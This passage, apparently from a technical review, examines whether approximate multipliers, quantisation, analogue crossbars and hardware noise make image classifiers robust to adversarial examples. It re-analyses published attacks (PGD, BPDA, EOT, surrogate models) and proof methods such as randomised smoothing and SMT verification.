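A badly chosen β can weaken an attack. With β fixed at 0.1, a full-precision network trained on adversarial examples was 61% accurate under PGD, compared with 49% when its scores were not scaled. When the scores are too small, softmax treats all the wrong classes as almost equally likely, so the gradient probably pushes the image towards all of them at once instead of towards the nearest one.

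Gradient-free attacks were less effective. The Square Attack, which adds random square patches and keeps those that bring the network closer to a misclassification, left the fully binarised ResNet-18 with 21% accuracy, compared with almost none under rescaled PGD at the same budget. Even with their results combined, ordinary PGD and the Square Attack could have missed adversarial examples for some images.

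Gupta and Ajanthan also tested whether binary weights help a genuinely robust network. They trained ResNet-18s on adversarial examples. Under the strongest attack on each, the full-precision network was 47% accurate and the binary-weight versions did worse, at 39% to 42%. On ImageNet they found no hidden gradients in low-precision networks, because designers usually keep the first and last layers in full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Ordinary FGSM and PGD fooled these networks completely.

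### An ensemble with 2-bit members

*EMPIR* (2020) aimed for both high accuracy and robustness by combining networks of different precision. On CIFAR-10, three networks decided by majority vote: one at full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. It reported better accuracy under four white-box attacks, with less than 25% overhead.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacked the three-network defence again. The original evaluation had already used a BPDA-style gradient for the low-precision layers, so the missing derivative wasn't the main problem. The new attack averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The original paper had reported 13.5% after 40 steps at a budget of 0.1. Since that budget is larger, the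 true accuracy there was at most 1.5%.

The same attack would suit Atoofian's ensemble of approximate multipliers, which also averages several outputs or takes a vote. The attacker could average the outputs of all the ensemble's versions and use the exact derivative for each. EMPIR also shows that a suitable gradient isn't enough if the attack stops too early.

### Defensive quantisation

Lin, Gan and Han proposed a different kind of defence, defensive quantisation, in 2019. Rounding can remove a small change to an activation, but it can also enlarge one. Suppose a layer rounds its values to multiples of 0.25. Both 0.30 and 0.35 become 0.25, so a change of 0.05 disappears. But if earlier layers have enlarged that change to 0.11, the value is 0.41 and rounds to 0.5. The change is now 0.25, five times its original size.

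Their solution was to train the network so that its layers don't enlarge changes much, which makes rounding more likely to remove them. This training is meant to limit how fast the scores can change, and such a limit can increase the robust radius itself. Adding an approximate multiplier after training imposes no such limit, and Ax-FPM tends to make each layer's responses larger.

*Defending with Errors* presents its transfer comparison with 4-bit networks as a comparison with defensive quantisation. But it describes only a standard 4-bit training method, DoReFa-Net, and doesn't mention any limit on how much the layers enlarge changes in their input. It may therefore have tested ordinary quantisation, and its results would then be little evidence about the defence that Lin and colleagues proposed.

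### 8-bit networks attacked directly

More recent work studies the 8-bit networks that small devices use. *David and Goliath* attacked 32-bit and 8-bit versions of several small networks. The table gives its results for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 as the accuracy after each attack, with the average L2 size of the change to the image in brackets. ZOO estimates a gradient from the output scores, GeoDA uses only labels, and AutoAttack is a package of four attacks.

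| Attack | 32-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, attacked directly | 8-bit, examples from the 32-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 7.7% (0.19) | 6.5% (1.38) | 69.7% (0.19) |
| GeoDA | 11.0% (0.77) | 13.0% (2.08) | 66.2% (0.77) |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 6.1% (0.65) | 82.3% (0.36) | 29.9% (0.65) |
| ZOO | 24.7% (0.31) | 87.5% (0.00) | 39.6% (0.31) |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% (0.17) | not run | 9.8% (0.17) |

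The Boundary Attack changed images seven times as much to fool the 8-bit network as to fool the 32-bit one, and the researchers infer that quantisation moves the decision boundary farther away. AutoAttack's result is hard to reconcile with a sevenfold increase in that distance. Adversarial examples it built on the 32-bit network cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%, and the average size of their changes was 0.17 (rounding to 8 bits might raise this to about 0.22). For most images, then, the Boundary Attack missed much smaller changes that would have fooled the 8-bit network.

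The 8-bit network could still have a somewhat larger radius. On the 32-bit network, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner needed an average change of 0.08, so the study's best upper bounds for the two networks differ by a factor of two or three. But those two attacks ran only on the 32-bit network, where they could use a gradient, so the difference might disappear with equally good attacks on both.

The Square Attack and ZOO did much worse when they attacked the 8-bit network directly than when they worked from the 32-bit one, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. ZOO changes one input value at a time and measures the effect on the network's scores. When the researchers estimated gradients by a similar method, 88% of the entries were zero on the 8-bit network, compared with 70% on the 32-bit one. They left out direct white-box attacks because the 8-bit format doesn't allow an exact gradient,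 and argued that converting the network back to 32 bits would only test transfer. BPDA is a third option, which uses the 8-bit network's outputs in the forward pass and the converted network's derivatives in the backward pass.

Huckelberry and colleagues worked around the missing gradient by training a surrogate. They sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit network, trained a full-precision network on the labels it returned, and ran PGD on this surrogate with a budget of 8/255. They used the same method against a 32-bit network. The surrogates' predictions matched their targets' on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images. The PGD examples lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the 32-bit network's from 84.8% to 40.2%. With FGSM, the accuracies fell to 50.0% and 51.1%, respectively.

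The researchers conclude that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, but its results on the 32-bit and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks were nearly identical. ZOO and the L∞ Square Attack, which use the network's scores, beat it only on the 32-bit network. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which use only labels, reduced accuracy on both networks more than the new attack did, though they needed thousands of queries per image and made larger changes on the 8-bit network. The two networks therefore seem about equally vulnerable, but the score-based attacks do badly on the 8-bit one. The comparison with the L∞ Square Attack also favours the new attack, whose budget of 0.03 was about three times as large. On a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, the new attack's results on the 32-bit and 8-bit versions were again within about two points of each other.

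Training a surrogate helps an attacker who has no smooth stand-in. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) applies this method to classifiers made of lookup tables instead of weights. It trains a small ordinary network to copy their scores, then runs FGSM, PGD and two related attacks on the copy.

Other recent papers disagree about how well attacks transfer to quantised networks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) reports that adversarial examples built on a full-precision network often work better against quantised networks than against full-precision ones. In *David and Goliath*, every attack transferred on CIFAR-10 worked less well on the 8-bit version. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that 2-bit and 4-bit networks kept more accuracy than 32-bit ones under small input changes, but lost it faster as the changes grew. Coarse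 rounding could be removing the smallest changes, or only hiding the gradient that the attacks needed.

### How similar an approximate multiplier is

None of these low-precision networks kept a clear advantage once researchers used an attack that suited it. Accuracy fell to about 0% for thermometer encoding and binarised networks and to 1.5% for the EMPIR ensemble, while an 8-bit network did no better than its 32-bit version against a surrogate attack. The approximate LeNet-5 would therefore probably lose much of its apparent robustness too. However, these cases aren't a random sample, because researchers tend to re-examine defences that already look suspicious, and a defence that survived would attract less attention.

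An approximate multiplier resembles these cases in the ways that matter most to an attacker. It is deterministic, it puts jumps into an otherwise smooth function, and Ax-FPM can also enlarge the scores. The attacker also has an advantage that was missing with the binarised networks. The exact network has the same weights as the approximate one, so the attacker can use the exact network's derivative as a ready-made substitute and its adversarial examples as starting points.

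The main difference is how well the stand-in fits. Rounding never moves a value by more than half a step, and a larger input never gives a smaller output, but Ax-FPM guarantees neither property. The binarised networks and the low-precision members of EMPIR were also trained with a stand-in gradient, so their designers already knew that it worked. Nobody has shown that one works for Ax-FPM, and the first BPDA attack on it might well do badly. If it does, the slope tables and the test with two runs per image would help show whether the network or the stand-in was responsible.

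## Random errors, analogue hardware and what can be proved

A network using Ax-FPM produces the same scores each time it processes the same image, which is partly why an attacker can hope to beat it with a stand-in gradient. *Defending with Errors* suggests removing that advantage with errors that change from run to run, produced either in the circuit or in software. Unlike Ax-FPM's errors, these would be random noise.

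### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A network with fixed errors computes

f̂(x) = h(x) + Δ(x),

where h(x) is the exact network's output and Δ(x) is an error that depends only on the image. With random errors, the network computes

f̂(x, ξ) = h(x) + Δ(x, ξ),

where the hardware draws a new ξ in every run. Running one image twice is usually enough to tell the two apart.

Some errors are set at random when a device is made and stay the same afterwards. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes a defence based on this kind of randomness, in which an optical processor applies one fixed random transformation. The function differs slightly between copies of the device, but it stays fixed for an attacker who has the device itself.

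Random errors also change what robustness means, because the robust radius assumes that each image has one label. A noisy network misclassifies an image with some probability q, and an attacker who may try k times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a network misclassifies an input with probability q = 0.05 on each independent try, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is 64%. Evaluators therefore have to state how often the network must be wrong before they count an attack as a success.

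Ax-FPM and quantisation are both deterministic, and both produce errors that depend on the input, since a rounding error depends on the number being rounded. Guesmi and colleagues nevertheless contrast the input-dependent errors of Ax-FPM with the "deterministic network" that quantisation produces. In the conference paper, they even write that the errors of bfloat16 don't depend on the input, but this remark is missing from the journal version.

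A deterministic network with a large robust radius can resist attackers even if they can predict its behaviour exactly. Lin, Gan and Han aimed for this in *Defensive Quantization* (2019). Under FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels, their best ordinary quantised network was 9.1 points less accurate than the full-precision one, while networks trained to limit the growth of perturbations did better than full precision. The gains appeared in both white-box and black-box tests, and the paper concludes that the method doesn't mask gradients. Comparing white-box and black-box results is only one of the usual checks for masking, and FGSM is a weak attack, but the proposed mechanism doesn't rely on the network being unpredictable.

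### A privacy guarantee without randomness

The theoretical explanation, based on work by Lecuyer and colleagues, is in an earlier preprint by Guesmi and colleagues. The conference paper refers readers to its appendix for this explanation, but its appendices only compare multipliers and list the layers of the quantised networks.

Lecuyer and colleagues add random noise inside a network and borrow a guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much a random calculation can reveal about one record in a database. A random procedure A is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two databases d and d′ at most 1 apart in a chosen measure, and any set S of possible outputs,

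P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget. For a classifier, the pixels play the part of the records. Let Eₖ(x) be the average score of class k over the noise, with scores between 0 and 1. If the classifier is private, a change of size 1 or less can't push the top class's average below (Eₖ(x) − δ) / e^ε, or raise another class's above e^ε · Eᵢ(x) + δ. The top class therefore stays on top if

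Eₖ(x) > e^(2ε) · Eᵢ(x) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

for every other class i.

The preprint assumes that the approximate network is private in this sense. A network with fixed errors can't be, unless it gives neighbouring images identical scores, in which case it is clearly robust without a theorem. Suppose it gives an image x the scores s and gives a neighbouring image different scores, and let S contain only s. The probability on the left of the definition is then 1 and the one on the right is 0, so δ must be at least 1. But with δ = 1, the condition for a stable label would require an average score above 2, which is impossible.

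Guesmi and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their defence are "input dependent rather than stochastic", but believe that the analysis still offers insight into how the defence works. The analysis can't guarantee robustness, though it may have suggested the idea.

### Randomised smoothing

The preprint also uses a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier h and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h gives most often over all such noisy copies. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B, then no change with an L2 size below

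R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the label that g returns. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The guarantee applies to g, but the preprint wrongly extends it to the approximate network. A classifier could label every image 3 except for one image very close to x, which it labels 8. Random noise practically never lands on that image, so p_A is 1 and the smoothed classifier never changes its label. The original classifier still has an adversarial example right next to x, and replacing its multiplier is not guaranteed to remove it. The preprint also uses softmax confidence in place of p_A, which is a separate problem.

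The theorem requires Gaussian noise of known size on the input, independent of the image and drawn afresh for each run, followed by a vote across the runs. The table compares these conditions with several kinds of hardware error. An undervolted chip runs at too low a voltage and makes occasional mistakes. Random precision means choosing the number of bits at random for each run.

| Source of error | Where it acts | Does the error depend on the image? | Does it change between runs? |
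|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-FPM | Individual products | Yes | No |
| Analogue chip, inaccurate programming | Stored weights | Only in its effect on the output | No |
| Analogue chip, output noise | Sums within a layer | Roughly not | Yes |
| Undervolted chip | Bits that arrive late or flip | Probably | Partly |
| Random precision | Rounding of numbers | Yes, once the precision is chosen | Yes |

None of these puts Gaussian noise on the pixels, and an ordinary device runs each image once, without a vote. Output noise in an analogue chip comes closest. If the noise after the first layer were Gaussian, and that layer could enlarge a change by a factor of at most L, a vote over many runs would give a guarantee of R / L for the image. Noise in later layers would not invalidate the guarantee, because the theorem allows h to be random. But the guarantee would hold only if the physical circuit produced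 Gaussian noise of the stated size.

A simpler option is to smooth the Ax-FPM network deliberately, by running it on many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added and taking a vote. The theorem holds for any classifier, however much its output jumps, but the number of runs limits the radius that can be proved. If all n runs agree, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 0.75 for 100 runs and 1.9 for 100,000. At 9 seconds per run for the simulated bfloat16 LeNet-5, 100 runs would take 15 minutes per image and 100,000 would take more than ten days.

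Such a guarantee would come mostly from the added noise. One would test whether Ax-FPM contributes anything by running the exact and approximate networks on the same noisy copies and comparing their values of p_A. This would compare two smoothed classifiers, but it wouldn't give the robust radius of either original network.

### Averaging the gradient over many runs

When a network is random, one run gives a gradient that may be useless in the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker follows the gradient of the average loss. Since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients,

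∇ₓ E[L(x, ξ)] = E[∇ₓ L(x, ξ)] ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓ L(x, ξₖ),

the attacker runs the network K times with fresh randomness and averages the results before each step.

Averaging a gradient over a few dozen runs can usually recover its sign, even when the noise is larger than the signal. Suppose a pixel's gradient varies between runs with a standard deviation a little over three times its mean. If the variation is roughly Gaussian, one run gives the right sign 62% of the time, an average of 10 runs 83%, and an average of 30 runs 95%.

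Athalye and colleagues used this method against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off some of a network's units at random in each run. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each step and corrected a numerical fault caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when an attack counted only if it fooled the network in all ten runs.

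Another defence resized each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and added random padding. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted its images to a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. When they used new patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

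They also combined EOT with BPDA to break image transformations that were both random and impossible to differentiate. Attacking a randomised version of Ax-FPM would require the same combination. If the attack used the exact multiplier's derivative as the stand-in, the backward pass would use the same weights every time, and only the activations and scores recorded on the forward pass would differ. The gradients might therefore vary less than the errors themselves.

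Randomness can still give real protection. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, separate two effects that are easy to confuse. If g is the gradient in one run, then for small changes the most that a single perturbation can raise the average loss is

ε · ‖E[g]‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. An attacker who could see the noise first, and choose a different perturbation for each run, could raise it by ε · E[‖g‖₁]. The second figure is never smaller. If the gradients in different runs point in very different directions, it can be much larger, and no single image exploits all the runs at once. More averaging helps an attacker estimate E[g], but it can't make E[g] any longer. An evaluation should therefore increase K until robust accuracy stops falling, since whatever protection disappears along the way came from a poor estimate.

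### Simulated memristive crossbars

Analogue hardware can multiply without a multiplier. In a crossbar, horizontal and vertical wires cross at memory devices whose conductances represent the weights. The inputs arrive as voltages, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up in each column:

Iⱼ = Σᵢ Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ.

Resistance in the wires and surrounding circuits makes the real currents differ from this formula.

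In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) simulated three crossbars whose outputs fell short of the correct values by 7%, 14% and 26% on average. They generated adversarial images using PGD with full knowledge of the weights but ordinary digital arithmetic, then tested the images on the crossbars. For the least accurate crossbar, the table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the gain in accuracy under PGD in percentage points.

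| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, digital | 92.44 | 71.42 | 69.56 |
| Clean accuracy, crossbar | 88.34 | 55.48 | 62.50 |
| Gain under PGD at 1/255 | 35.34 | 22.69 | 9.90 |

The gains appear only at a very small perturbation budget. Beyond 2/255, the digital networks' accuracy fell to zero and the crossbars recovered none of it.

Gains against the Square Attack were larger, averaging 24 to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Roy and colleagues reason that because this attack uses no gradient, the crossbar must offer robustness by changing the network's decisions. But the attack queried the digital network and stopped as soon as that network was wrong, so this is another transfer result. The crossbar may be just as easy to fool if attacked directly.

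Although these experiments concern analogue hardware, they resemble defensive approximation. Roy and colleagues simulated the circuit with a small neural network that predicts the output current from the voltages and conductances. The model's errors are fixed, large and dependent on the input, and the classifiers ran on it without retraining.

They then gave the attacker access to the hardware. Their "Hardware-in-Loop" attack is BPDA, with the crossbar in the forward pass and ideal multiplication in the backward pass. Roy and colleagues report that such attacks circumvent the robustness, to a degree that depends on how closely the attacker's crossbar matches the target. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* describes the same experiments a little more cautiously, saying that full access "significantly diminishes" the gain. The gradient-free version of the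 informed attack was much weaker, because slow simulation limited the Square Attack to 30 queries instead of 1,000.

This result is the best guide among the hardware results to how Ax-FPM would fare against BPDA, though an imperfect one. The current in a resistive circuit changes fairly smoothly with the voltage, so the ideal derivative probably suits a crossbar better than it suits a multiplier whose output jumps.

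### IBM's phase-change chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, used a real chip that stores weights as the conductances of phase-change memory devices. Programming a device never gives exactly the intended conductance, and this error stays fixed. The conductance also fluctuates whenever the chip reads it. Lammie and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network with noise in its weights so that it would tolerate both errors. Its accuracy on the chip was 84.31%, about 4 percentage points lower than in floating point.

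They tried PGD, the Square Attack and the one-pixel attack. All three succeeded least often on the chip, more often on a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, more often still on the retrained network in floating point, and most often on the original network. This comparison somewhat overstates the chip's advantage, because its adversarial images came from a software model of it, whereas the attacks on every other platform ran on that platform. But the software model agreed well with the chip when they attacked the model directly, so poor transfer is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

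The Square and one-pixel attacks don't use gradients, but their searches can still fail because of random errors. Both attacks keep a change if it moves the network's scores in the right direction, and noise in the scores can make a useless change look good. Here too, an attacker can reduce the problem by averaging the scores from several runs before each decision.

To test an attacker who has the chip, Lammie and colleagues had to deal with weights that nobody knows exactly. They describe estimating each layer's weights from its recorded inputs x_b and noisy outputs y_b, by choosing the matrix Ĝ that minimises

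Σ_b ‖Ĝ x_b − y_b‖.

The attacker then uses Ĝ to calculate gradients. Even these attacks were less effective against the noisy hardware, so some protection remained. This result comes from a physical device and is the most encouraging one for analogue hardware. But fitting Ĝ to many inputs averages out noise in the estimated weights, whereas EOT averages the gradient over many runs of the same image. A convincing test would use EOT and show that the protection remains as the number of runs grows.

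Lammie and colleagues also simulated one kind of noise at a time, adjusting each so that it reduced clean accuracy by the same 5%. Noise that changed between runs gave no more protection against PGD than noise drawn once and kept. If unpredictability stopped the attack, the changing noise should have given more protection. This suggests that Ax-FPM would not become much safer if its errors varied, although the experiment used small Gaussian errors and a network trained to tolerate noise.

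Noise added to a layer's outputs protected the network better than noise in its weights. Lammie and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while the effect of output noise doesn't. They conclude that this dependence matters and the location of the noise hardly does, but their design can't separate the two, because all the weight noise was input-dependent and none of the output noise was. Their explanation also conflicts with that of Guesmi and colleagues, who attribute Ax-FPM's advantage over quantisation to the input-dependence of its errors.

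### Random precision and low voltage

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes hardware that quantises an adversarially trained network to a randomly chosen precision, or number length, each time the network is used. Adversarial examples built at one precision transferred poorly to any other. Robust accuracy averaged over the precisions was also higher than that of the full-precision networks, which scored 51.2% or 47.1% depending on how they were trained.

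These results concern attacks built at a single precision. An attacker who knows the list of precisions can run the image at all of them and average the gradients. With six precisions, this takes six runs per step and gives the exact average. *EMPIR*'s mixed-precision ensemble fell to 1.5% accuracy under a similar attack, but it lacked the adversarial training that *2-in-1 Accelerator* starts from. Under this attack, random switching would probably lose much of its extra protection and keep most of what the training provides, but the transfer results aren't enough to determine either amount.

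*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) uses a power-saving technique, lowering a chip's supply voltage, as a defence. Lower voltage slows the chip's circuits, and below a certain point some signals arrive too late. The paper cites earlier experiments in which a neural-network accelerator running below its safe voltage produced bit flips.

Timing errors are only partly random. Some routes through a circuit are slower than others, and the numbers involved determine whether a calculation uses a slow route, so one product may fail repeatedly while another never does. Temperature and small variations in voltage add a random element. Repeating one multiplication a thousand times at a fixed voltage would show how much its errors vary. An attacker can treat the chip like an approximate multiplier to the extent that the errors repeat, and can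 average over repeated runs to deal with the rest. Testing whether the chip correctly classifies adversarial images built on a chip at normal voltage would not measure its resistance to either attack.

### A noise defence from 2026

*DIGN* is a software defence, but Ye and colleagues tested it against attackers who average over its random noise. It freezes an adversarially trained network, adds small modules with about 6% of the original parameter count, and trains them to work with Gaussian noise on the image. In use, the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, smooths the image with 50 passes of a filter, and makes one prediction.

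On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one version scored 76.1% under AutoAttack, against 47.0% for an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same design. Clean accuracy was about 82% for both. Adding noise to the original network, without the new modules, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 39.0%. This is another reason to doubt that randomising a multiplier would by itself make a network safer.

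The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, in per cent, as the attacker averages more gradients per step.

| Gradients averaged | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.90 | 80.49 |
| 30 | 68.67 | 79.67 |

Ye and colleagues see the small drop in the right-hand column as a sign of stability. Their own measurements suggest that 30 gradients may be far too few. Without the filter, the gradients from two noise draws had an average cosine of only 0.00095, so they were almost at right angles. If the gradients are of similar length, an average of K of them has a cosine with the true mean gradient of roughly

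1 / √(1 + 1050/K).

For K = 30 this is 0.17, and it reaches 0.70 only at about K = 1,000. For the network with noise but no new modules, the average cosine was 0.43, and ten gradients would give 0.94. Training had evidently made the gradient much harder to estimate. The filtered system may behave differently, but an attack with so few samples can't show that its protection is permanent.

Less direct attacks did better than PGD, which is another warning sign. PGD with exact gradients left 79.6% accuracy, while the Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, left 75.7%, and an attack that ignored the noise and used a false derivative for the filter left 75.8%. The Square Attack had up to 5,000 queries per image, each averaging 20 predictions, so the reason may be that PGD had too little computing time. Either way, the PGD figure overstates the robustness. Guesmi and Shafique's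 *DRIFT*, which Ye and colleagues name as a direct precedent, also lost accuracy when the attacker averaged more runs.

*DIGN* adds independent Gaussian noise to the image, as the smoothing theorem requires, and lacks only the vote. But adding a vote wouldn't prove the reported result. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than 17 times the standard deviation of the noise. Even if 100,000 runs all agreed, the theorem would guarantee a radius of only about 0.38.

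### Proofs about the arithmetic that runs

Fixed errors have an important advantage over random ones because the network is still an ordinary function, so a computer can in principle prove facts about it. A verifier takes an image x with label y and checks whether any x′ within the budget gets a different label. To check this for the network on the chip, it has to use the chip's arithmetic.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) formally checked the robustness of quantised networks in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* They translated a small digit classifier into logical formulas about individual bits and gave these to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. They found that a network can be robust for an image at one bit width, vulnerable at a larger one and robust again at a still larger one. A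 proof that the real-valued network is robust also does not establish that its quantised versions are.

For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight of 0.7. It multiplies the input by the weight and returns label A if the result is at least 1. The input is 1.54, and the attacker may change it by 0.1.

| Weight stored with | Stored value | Score at 1.54 | Lowest score in the budget | Robust? |
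|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.7 | 1.078 | 1.008 | Yes |
| 2 binary places | 0.75 | 1.155 | 1.080 | Yes |
| 4 binary places | 0.6875 | 1.059 | 0.990 | No |
| 6 binary places | 0.703125 | 1.083 | 1.013 | Yes |

All four versions classify the original input correctly. Rounding happens to move the weight up, then down, then up again, and whether an attack can change the label depends on the direction. A more accurate multiplier therefore doesn't necessarily make a network more or less robust, and testing a few designs won't reveal a rule that holds for the rest.

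Even ordinary floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof of robustness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard looked for images that a verifier would only just declare robust. Near these images they found inputs that the real network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled out such misclassifications. The verifier had ignored rounding errors, which are normally tiny but were large enough to cause misclassification near the limit of the proof.

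Ax-FPM's errors are millions of times larger, so a proof about the exact network establishes very little about the approximate one. Adding a general allowance for error doesn't work well either. Suppose a unit adds the products 10 and −9, and the multiplier may make each up to 66% too large in magnitude. The exact sum is 1, but the verifier can only place the approximate sum between −4.9 and 7.6. After two layers, the bounds on the final scores would probably be too wide to prove anything. The verifier needs a model of how the error depends on the numbers being multiplied.

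That requires a full description of the device: how the adders are wired, in what order the network adds its products, and how it rounds the sums. A published simulator could supply this if the real chip matches it bit for bit.

The multiplications might then be easy for the verifier. If the array contains only AMA5 adders, each bit of a mantissa product is the logical AND of one weight bit and one input bit. The weights are known, so each product bit is either always 0 or a copy of one input bit. A common version of LeNet-5 performs about 360,000 multiplications per image in its convolution layers. Describing them all would take almost 200 million full adders with exact 24-bit array multipliers and none with AMA5 arrays.

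The additions are the harder part. They remain exact, there are almost as many of them as multiplications, and each requires the circuit to align two floating-point numbers first. The solver would also have to handle all 784 pixels at once, and with 8-bit images and a budget of 0.1, each mid-grey pixel can take 51 values. A complete proof for the approximate LeNet-5 is probably out of reach of methods that reason about every bit.

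Verifiers for real-valued networks scale better because they enclose each nonlinear function between two straight lines. One could do the same for Ax-FPM. For a fixed weight, the bfloat16 version has only 128 possible mantissa products, so a program could find the tightest pair of lines that encloses them all and pass the lines to an existing verifier. This would be sound, provided the verifier also allowed for rounding in the sums and in its own calculations. How much it could prove would depend on how far the products deviate from a straight line.

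Noisy hardware is harder to verify. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so we can only prove that the label is safe with some probability. Programming errors also differ from one analogue chip to the next, so a proof would have to cover the whole range of weights that the factory might produce.

A realistic first test would use a digit classifier with a few dozen units and the bfloat16 multiplier, and would allow changes to only a handful of pixels. The solver would run on the exact and approximate versions of the same network with steadily larger perturbation budgets. Any adversarial example it found would be genuine, and found without using a gradient. If it found none, that would prove that none exists within those limits. The largest budget at which each version was proved to have no adversarial examples would give the first direct comparison of their robustness.
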